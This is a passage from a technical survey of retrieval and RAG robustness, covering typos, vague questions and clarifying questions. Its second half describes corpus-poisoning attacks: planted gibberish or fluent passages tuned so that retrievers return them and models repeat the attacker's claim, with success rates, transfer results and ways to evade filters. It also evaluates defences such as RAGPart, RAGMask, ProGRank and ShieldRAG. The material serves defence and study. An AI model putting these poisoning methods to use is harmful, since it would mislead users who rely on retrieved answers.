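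| BioASQ (biomedical) | BGE (dense) | 36.1% | 33.0% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | BM25 | 45.2% | 25.0% | 33.4% | 35.9% |

The table gives little support for the study's conclusion that typos hurt sparse retrievers less than dense ones. BM25 lost a smaller share than BGE only on HotpotQA (11% against 12%), and it lost more on Natural Questions (28% against 23%). The table shows much more clearly that padding hurts BM25, which lost 45% on BioASQ.

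One test isolated the answering step by giving three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters only the correct documents. The models mostly handled typos in 10% of the words, so light typos harm answers mainly by worsening retrieval. Vaguer questions led to worse answers even with the correct documents, and padding caused large losses on BioASQ, so better retrieval alone would not fix either problem.

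When BGE and Llama 3.1 were tested together on Natural Questions, changes in the final answers correlated more with changes in retrieval (0.27 to 0.40) than with changes in the answers Llama gave from correct documents (0.03 to 0.15). For vaguer questions on BioASQ, the correlation with retrieval was the weaker of the two (0.15 versus 0.33). All these correlations are modest, so neither retrieval nor answer generation fully explains the losses.

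*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine answering models on recent reports about finance, economics and public policy. Given the correct document and an altered question, the models responded correctly 55% to 65% of the time. When the question stayed the same and the documents changed, the range was 36% to 51%. Some of the altered documents lacked the answer, and a model that didn't already know it had to say so. Both ranges include mistakes the models would have made with the original question and document, so they don't measure how much the alterations reduced accuracy.

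Even so, Zeng and colleagues found that changing the question affected answers less than changing the documents did. This is another reason to protect retrieval first, at least when the question is still complete.

### When a research agent lacks a detail

Deep research agents search the web many times and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested what these agents do when a question lacks important details.

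One study collected the questions that three junior researchers put to an agent over two weeks, to find out which details people leave out. When an answer was unsatisfactory, the researchers reworded the question and tried again. In 176 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first. About 45% of the first versions lacked limits such as a period, place or population, 37% lacked a precise term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which things to compare. Some lacked more than one of these.

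A language model then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks. For example, "non-aspirin NSAIDs" became "pain relievers". The researchers checked the results by hand. They ran three agents, each with at most 15 uses of its tools, and scored how well the reports covered what the original question asked for. These are the scores for the complete questions and for versions with all three kinds of detail removed:

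| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.791 → 0.294 | 0.477 → 0.308 | 0.457 → 0.258 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.610 → 0.215 | 0.524 → 0.377 | 0.391 → 0.214 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 → 0.334 | 0.438 → 0.207 | 0.431 → 0.259 |

The scores fell by between 28% and 65%. (The paper gives the smallest loss as 25.8%, but its own scores give 28%.) Removing limits or precise terms generally did more harm than removing preferences.

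Much of this loss is unavoidable for a system that doesn't ask for clarification, since it can't reliably guess a missing country or year. A report can answer the vague question well and still score badly against the original question. One original question was about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

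The share of cited documents that supported the report's claims did not fall significantly. A report can therefore be well sourced and still answer the wrong question, and readers cannot detect this from its citations.

#### Asking, assuming or going on

With all three kinds of detail removed, the agents usually went on as if nothing were missing. The ranges cover the three benchmarks:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Went on without comment |
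|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0% to 1% | 13% to 51% | 48% to 87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13% to 18% | 8% to 33% | 55% to 74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1% to 2% | 6% to 18% | 80% to 93% |

In three of the four conditions, reports lost more coverage when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice the gap. This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. As Wen and colleagues point out, agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, and those questions would be harder anyway. A fair test would have an agent answer the same questions with and without stating an assumption.

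Wen and colleagues did not separately score the runs in which the agent asked the user a question. If GPT-5.4's questions scored zero on ResearchQA, the reports it did write averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.215 for all its runs, and its loss would be about 57% rather than 65%. A benchmark with no user to reply penalises an agent for asking, even when asking is sensible.

### Asking a clarifying question

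A system can ask for the missing detail before it searches, which requires no change to the retriever. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify-Then-Search*, measured the benefit on 518 questions based on queries to the Chinese search engine Baidu. They removed details such as the time or place from each question and kept the full version hidden. The test had four steps:

1. A language model reads the vague question and asks one, two or three clarifying questions.
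2. A simulated user answers from the full version, or replies "unknown" if it doesn't contain the answer.
3. Another model rewrites the vague question using only these replies.
4. A search agent, WebDancer, answers the rewritten question.

The score, from 0 to 100, is the weighted share of facts recovered from an earlier WebDancer run on the full question. It was 19.4 without clarification. It rose to 22.5–26.5 after one clarifying question, depending on which of seven models asked it, and to 26.2–28.3 after three.

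Between 60% and 70% of single clarifying questions produced no information because the reply was "unknown". Questions about location did worst, with 75% to 87% of replies "unknown", yet Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about location nearly half the time. Real users would probably give more useful replies, since they know more about their needs than they typed.

Asking more questions didn't always improve the score. When GPT-5.2 asked three questions instead of one, the share of conversations that produced no information fell from 62% to 19%, but the score stayed at about 26.

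The size of the gain also depends heavily on which model judges the answers. Huang and colleagues used a model from Baidu's ERNIE family to decide which facts an answer contained. With this judge, one question from GPT-5.2 added 7.0 points. The gain was 2.1 points with a GPT judge and 2.4 with a Claude judge. Asking helped under all three judges, but the smaller gains make an extra turn in the conversation much less attractive.

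Models seldom ask for clarification unless instructed to. *Knowing but Not Showing* reports that they can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely mention the ambiguity when they answer. Retrieved documents make them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question is ambiguous. A separate check for ambiguity before the first search is therefore a reasonable design.

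#### When asking is worth it

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes recent methods for deciding whether to ask the user a question. The system estimates how much a reply would improve the result and compares this with the effort the reply requires.

Suppose half the people who type "jaguar speed" want the car and half want the animal. An assistant that always answers about the car will be wrong half the time, so a question that resolves the ambiguity adds 0.5 right answers per user. If 90% want the car, the question adds only 0.1. If the effort of replying offsets the benefit of 0.2 right answers, asking is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

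GPT-5.2's single questions to the simulated user brought out the missing detail only 38% of the time. At that rate, the gain in the evenly split case falls to 0.19, slightly less than the penalty for asking.

An agent may also be able to find the missing detail by searching. This saves the user's attention, which matters more when one person supervises several agents. However, a search can't reveal whether a user who typed "jaguar" meant the animal or the car.

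#### A hidden cost to the user

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful with the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received prepared answers, two-thirds of which broke one of the stated requirements. One answer proposed a smart lock that would arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

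| | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered clarifying questions were also more satisfied and felt better understood. At these acceptance rates, the questions would have to reduce the share of flawed answers by a quarter to keep people from accepting more flawed answers than they would without the questions (0.39/0.52 = 0.75).

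That estimate may be too harsh. People who weren't asked questions got answers that matched their tastes only by chance, so some probably rejected a flawed answer for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Zheng and colleagues found that people named the actual mistake 38% of the time without questions and 30% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The evidence is stronger for mistakes close to the subject of a question. Of the people who had answered questions, 23% named the mistake when it concerned a part of the decision they had been asked about, compared with 37% when it concerned another part. After an assistant asks how a user wants a lock installed, the user seems less likely to check the installation date. Showing the user's fixed requirements beside the answer may not prevent this, because participants had them on screen throughout.

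### Stating an assumption or covering several meanings

Stating an assumption adds almost no work for the user. A system answering "jaguar speed" can state at the start that the report covers the car, so a reader who wanted the animal can stop and ask again. This doesn't improve the first answer, and the coverage scores in Wen and colleagues' study don't measure the time it saves. It suits a quick search better than a long report, where the user may have waited several minutes before seeing the assumption.

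The system can also return results for several meanings. Suppose 80% of users want the car and 20% the animal, and one good page is enough for any of them. Ten pages about the car would satisfy only the 80%, while seven about the car and three about the animal can satisfy everyone if each set includes a good page. However, users who need many pages about one meaning get fewer of them. The system can build the mixed list by searching for each meaning separately and reserving places for each. Merging the results by reciprocal rank fusion would not guarantee those places, because it favours pages that appear in several lists.

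Covering several meanings is riskier in a written answer, because each one takes up space. In a question about the nets that a fungus uses to trap worms, Wen and colleagues replaced the species name with "a fungus". DR Tulu's answer covered several trapping fungi and also structures in mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. But when they replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" in another question, the answer covered the original materials along with others, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

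Two examples are too few to show how often a broader answer works, but they suggest that it depends on how well the answer still covers what the user needed. The answer about adsorbents included the right materials, while the one about fungi lost its focus on the right species. This is less of a risk with a list of search results, since readers can skip the pages about other meanings.

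## Planted passages and the filters that catch them

Corpus poisoning is possible wherever outsiders can add text to a collection, such as a wiki, a forum or a product catalogue. When Li and colleagues planted ten passages among 2.7 million, at least one reached Contriever's top 20 for 78.8% of Natural Questions (NQ) queries, but none reached GTE's top 20 for any query. Several defences stop most such attacks without changing the retriever's weights, but some also make the retriever miss many relevant documents.

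### Keyword stuffing and its dense counterpart

The simple form of the attack on BM25 is keyword stuffing, in which a page repeats words that people are likely to search for. In the imaginary collection from the BM25 example, an ordinary page that contains "ontario" and "party" once each scores 6.19 for the query "ontario party". A page of the same length that contains each word ten times scores about 12.2. Further repetition adds little because the formula caps the score at 13.6. The stuffed page also gains nothing on queries that use other words.

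The attacker targets a dense retriever by tuning a passage until its vector is close to the vectors of many queries. The retriever can then return that one passage for a group of related questions, including some that share no words with it. The text doesn't have to make sense. The planted passages in Li and colleagues' tests were strings of word fragments in several languages and scripts.

The tuning relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in a network's input would change its score. BM25 has no trained weights or vectors from which to compute gradients. It counts words, and counts change only in whole steps. The gradient-based attack therefore doesn't apply to BM25, but BM25 still isn't safe, because anyone can see from its formula which words raise a score.

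### How often eight retrievers returned planted passages

Li and colleagues assumed the worst case, an attacker with full access to the retriever. They tuned the passages on training queries and then ran separate test queries. An attack succeeded if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20:

| Retriever | NQ, 10 planted | NQ, 50 planted | MS MARCO, 50 planted | HotpotQA, 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
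| Contriever | 78.8% | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3% | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3 | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| Linq | 4.5% | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | 0.8% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| DIVER | 10.6% | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4% | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |

Contriever is the only one of the eight that ranks by the dot product, which grows with the length of a document's vector. In the earlier example, the query "car" had a dot product of 0.96 with the automobile page and 0.28 with the carrot page. If the carrot page's vector were four times as long, its score would rise to 1.12 and the page would rank first, even though the vector's direction would not have changed. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the carrot page's score would stay at 0.28.

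BGE-M3 is also a BERT-style encoder, but it uses cosine similarity and fared far better than Contriever, so the scoring method probably explains more of Contriever's weakness than its architecture does. Li and colleagues conclude that LLM-based retrievers resist poisoning better than the older encoders. This is true of Qwen3, GTE and ReasonIR, but DIVER and ReasonEmbed returned planted passages more often than BGE-M3 on MS MARCO.

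Larger models in the Qwen3 family were harder to poison. With 50 planted passages on HotpotQA, the attack success rate was 25.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 11.0% for the 8-billion-parameter one. On MS MARCO, retrievers whose document vectors were more crowded together tended to be easier to poison, with a correlation of 0.91 across seven models.

A low rate in the table may be partly due to the attack stopping too early. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) ran a similar gradient-based attack on the retriever E5, and the attack's success rate rose from 16% to 90% when they let the tuning run about three times as long. A retriever that resists tuned gibberish may also still be vulnerable to simpler tricks. An older and smaller GTE model returned documents containing gradient-tuned text for only 10% of NQ queries, but it returned documents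 containing a pasted copy of the question for 63%. GTE's perfect score in Li and colleagues' test is therefore encouraging, but it covers only one kind of attack.

#### Passages made for a different model

Li and colleagues also took the passages they had tuned for each retriever and planted them in the collections of the other seven. The success rate stayed below 1% for every pairing, even with Contriever as the target. Tuned gibberish seems to exploit peculiarities specific to one model.

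Keeping a model private may not protect it, because an attacker may be able to train a close copy from the system's outputs and tune passages on it. The better the copy, the closer the results could come to those in the table. Li and colleagues did not test this, partly because a poor copy would make the target look safer than it is.

Readable text also transfers to other retrievers much better than gibberish does. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, used Contriever to make one fluent, on-topic passage per question. These passages reached the top ten of five other retrievers for 57% to 73% of questions. Any good retriever will place a passage near a question if the two are very similar in meaning.

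### RAGPart: averaging the fragments

Pathmanathan and colleagues designed two defences that act before a language model reads anything. RAGPart rests on the observation that a fragment of a document usually gets a vector similar to that of the whole document. It works in four steps:

1. The system cuts every document into five fragments and encodes each one separately.
2. It averages the vectors of every possible combination of three fragments. There are ten combinations, so each document gets ten vectors.
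3. It puts each combination in its own index and searches all ten.
4. It returns the documents that appear in the most result lists.

With dot products, the score of an averaged vector is the average of the fragments' scores. Suppose each fragment of a relevant document scores 0.6, while an unrelated document has one planted fragment that scores 0.9 and four others that score 0.1. The unrelated document's highest average over three fragments is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.37, so the relevant document ranks above it in all ten searches.

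If two fragments are planted, three of the ten combinations contain both and score 0.63, so the planted document wins only those three searches. With three planted fragments, it wins seven. An attacker therefore has to spread the planted text over more than half of the document. Even then, neither success nor failure is guaranteed, because a real system returns several documents and may still include one that does well in only a few searches.

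### RAGMask: hiding suspicious tokens

RAGMask leaves the index as it is and checks documents after the search:

1. The retriever finds more documents than the system needs.
2. The system hides one short stretch of a document at a time, for example ten tokens, and recomputes the document's similarity to the query.
3. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a set limit, the system deletes that stretch.
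4. It scores the cleaned documents again and keeps the best ones.

RAGMask is based on the idea that an unrelated document gets its high score from the planted tokens and will drop once they are gone. But a genuine document may also get much of its score from a few words, such as those in the only sentence that names the Ontario party, and RAGMask can delete those too.

### What the two defences cost

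To test both defences, Pathmanathan and colleagues took documents unrelated to a question and altered them so that the retriever would return them for it. They added gradient-tuned text, pasted in the question, or had a trained language model rewrite the document fluently to resemble the question. These are averages over four retrievers on NQ. The first column of figures gives the share of queries for which the retriever found a relevant document when there was no attack, and the others give the attacks' success rates:

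| Defence | Relevant document found, no attack | Gradient-tuned text | Pasted question | Fluent rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 44.0% | 70.5% | 80.3% |
| RAGPart | 49.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| RAGMask | 60.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% | 6.8% |

Both defences stop nearly all of these attacks, but they also make retrieval worse on clean queries. Overall, RAGPart loses a third of the successful searches and RAGMask almost a fifth, so Pathmanathan and colleagues are too generous when they write that the defences preserve retrieval quality. For Contriever, the share of successful searches fell from 78% to 54% with RAGPart and to 69% with RAGMask. For ANCE, it fell from 55% to 18% with RAGPart and to 35% with RAGMask. These losses affect every user, while an attack may affect only a few queries.

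RAGPart's loss is probably due to its short fragments. NQ passages average 79 words, so a fifth of one is about 16 words and may not name the passage's subject. Cutting documents into more fragments increases the loss. In a separate test on FiQA, the share of successful searches fell from 74% without the defence to 60% with five fragments and 26% with twenty.

RAGMask's loss depends on its settings. On FiQA, with a limit of 0.01 and 10 hidden tokens, it found a relevant document for 66% of queries and let 7% of the fluent attacks through. With a limit of 0.05 and 25 hidden tokens, it found a relevant document for 71% of queries and let 9% of the attacks through. The second combination is a better balance for most purposes, although different settings might work better for a particular system's queries.

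RAGPart encodes about the same amount of text as ordinary indexing, but it stores and searches ten vectors per document. Adding RAGPart to an existing system requires encoding the whole collection again, as retraining would. RAGMask does its extra encoding during the search. Checking 20 documents of 200 tokens, with ten tokens hidden at a time, takes 400 encoder runs per query.

Neither defence can catch a false passage that is naturally close to the query. For the question "Where is Mount Everest located?", a passage that places the mountain in Spain is as on-topic as one that places it between Nepal and Tibet. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that a later stage has to deal with such passages, because a retriever measures similarity, not truth. Their defences are better suited to catching pages such as a product listing that a seller has altered to appear in unrelated searches.

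### ProGRank: reranking by how steady the match is

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, keep every passage whole and test how stable its match with the query is. They assume that a tuned passage often depends on a few fragile features, so small disturbances should affect it more than a genuine one. The method has five steps:

1. The retriever scores a pool of candidate passages by cosine similarity.
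2. The system scores each passage another 20 times, randomly dropping some of its tokens and some of the network's internal signals each time.
3. After each run, it computes how the score would respond to small changes in a fixed subset of the retriever's weights. This response is a gradient, and the weights themselves stay unchanged.
4. It gives the passage one penalty if the 20 gradients disagree and another if some of them stray far from the average.
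5. It subtracts the penalties from the original score and reranks the pool.

For the first penalty, the system measures agreement as

agreement = |average gradient| / √(average of |gradient|²)

where the bars stand for a vector's length. The penalty is −ln(agreement). If every run gives the gradient (1, 0), the agreement is 1 and the penalty is 0. If half the runs give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), the agreement is 0.71 and the penalty is about 0.35.

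Yin and colleagues tested ProGRank with three attacks and three language models. Without a defence, the models gave the attacker's answer to 76% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset. With ProGRank, the share was 0% on all three datasets. When the attacker took the defence into account, the share rose to between 2% and 3%.

Even when a filter blocks the attacker's answer, the model may not give the right one. With ProGRank, the models answered 38% to 45% of the attacked questions correctly. GRADA, an earlier graph-based reranker, let through 5.5% of the attacks on NQ, but models using it answered correctly 57% of the time, compared with 38% for ProGRank. GRADA was also faster, taking 0.9 seconds per query on average, compared with 4.7 for ProGRank.

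The effect on questions without planted passages was mixed. Word overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA and from 0.235 to 0.202 on MS MARCO. On NQ, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 17.5% to 22.5%, but the margin of error was wide.

The size of the penalties may explain the losses. If a passage's gradients differ from their average by 20% in the less steady runs, the second penalty alone subtracts about 0.7 from a score that can't exceed 1. Scores for candidates for the same query often differ by much less, so stability can affect the ranking more than relevance does. A genuine passage that matches the query through a single rare name could be ranked far too low.

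These tests used small pools, with 100 queries per dataset and 50 clean passages for each query. In a large collection, the system would have to apply ProGRank to the top results of an ordinary search. Yin and colleagues leave testing that setup to future work.

### Combining several layers

Fluent planted text gets past lightweight filters: a check for improbable wording caught 94% of the gibberish passages in Qian's tests but only 9% of the fluent ones. Qian therefore also tried combinations of stronger defences. One of them, passage isolation, has the language model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then takes a majority vote. With one planted passage per NQ question, the results were:

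| Defence | Answers that endorse the planted claim | Added time or total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | – |
| BM25 and dense search combined | 52.3% | not given |
| The same with a reranker | 41.5% | 0.12 seconds more |
| Passage isolation, five passages | 38.2% | 5 times as long |
| Combined search, reranker and isolation, five passages | 25.6% | 6 times as long |
| The same with ten passages | 21.3% | 11 times as long |

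Adding BM25 helps only a little, since a fluent passage on the right topic naturally contains many of the query's words. The reranker helps more and adds a modest delay. When the attacker prepared for both, the share of answers that endorsed the planted claim rose from 41.5% to 44.1%. Even the slowest combination failed on about one question in five.

A majority vote also depends on genuine passages outnumbering the planted ones. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested systems that retrieve five passages per question. They planted five passages for each question, using a mixture of three attack methods, and compared their layered defence with several others, including RobustRAG, which also combines answers from separate passages.

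ShieldRAG works in three stages:

1. It computes a BM25-style score for each retrieved passage and discards those outside a set range. A very high score may be a sign of keyword stuffing. The language model then answers the question from each remaining passage separately.
2. The model rewrites the question once for each candidate answer, and the system searches again without the passages that produced those answers.
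3. The model removes conflicting and unsupported claims from the new passages. It then writes the final answer from what is left and from its own knowledge.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) with five planted passages per question. The last row gives the same model's accuracy when it answers from memory:

| System | Right answer, NQ | Attacker's answer, NQ | Right answer, HotpotQA | Attacker's answer, HotpotQA |
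|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30% | 64% | 10% | 88% |
| RobustRAG | 29% | 58% | 12% | 84% |
| Astute RAG | 64% | 20% | 39% | 44% |
| TrustRAG | 68% | 13% | 45% | 21% |
| ShieldRAG | 77% | 5% | 57% | 14% |
| No retrieval | 81% | – | 56% | – |

ShieldRAG held up best against planted passages and lost no accuracy on clean collections. With no planted passages, it answered 87% of the NQ questions correctly, compared with 79% for ordinary RAG. Qian's figures aren't directly comparable, because the attacks and the number of planted passages differ.

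Under heavy attack, however, ShieldRAG was about as accurate as the same model without retrieval. Astute RAG and TrustRAG also compare the retrieved text with what the model learned in training. This works well for public facts, which make up these datasets, but training data contains much less about private documents or recent events.

ShieldRAG's lexical filter improves accuracy, but searching with several candidate answers improves it more. Removing the filter lowered accuracy on NQ from 77% to 70%, while searching with only one candidate answer lowered it to 60%. The second search still returned planted passages for 58% of the NQ questions, so the later stages prevented most of the remaining harm.

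Wei and colleagues say that the filter's lower limit removes passages with too little word overlap, but they set it at −1.5. By their formula, a passage that contains none of the query's words scores 0, so the limit would not remove it.

An attacker who knows the filter can partly evade it. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the planted HotpotQA passages until their scores fell within the accepted range. With up to ten rewrites per question, the average number of planted passages that passed the first filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27, and the share of answers that matched the attacker's answer rose from 20% to 27%.

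If all five passages pass the first filter, ShieldRAG calls the language model 13 times for one question, while ordinary RAG calls it once. Five of the 13 calls are for candidate answers, five are for rewritten questions, and three are to prepare and write the final answer.

### No help with ordinary typos

RAGPart, RAGMask, ProGRank and ShieldRAG's filter do not repair misspelled queries. They evaluate passages against the query as typed, so a document the retriever missed because of a typo stays missing. RAGPart and RAGMask could add to these losses, since they already lose relevant documents when the spelling is correct. Of the layers described here, the reranker is the most likely to help with both planted passages and misspelled queries, because it can also restore some of the ranking quality lost to typos.

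Training on misspelled queries moves a misspelled query closer to its clean version, but it doesn't necessarily protect against a planted passage, which can lie close to both.

Rewording the question sometimes defeats an attack by accident. About a third of Qian's successful attacks failed on at least one of three rewordings, most often because the new wording changed which passages the retriever found. A typo might do the same, but it could also push the right document out of the results.
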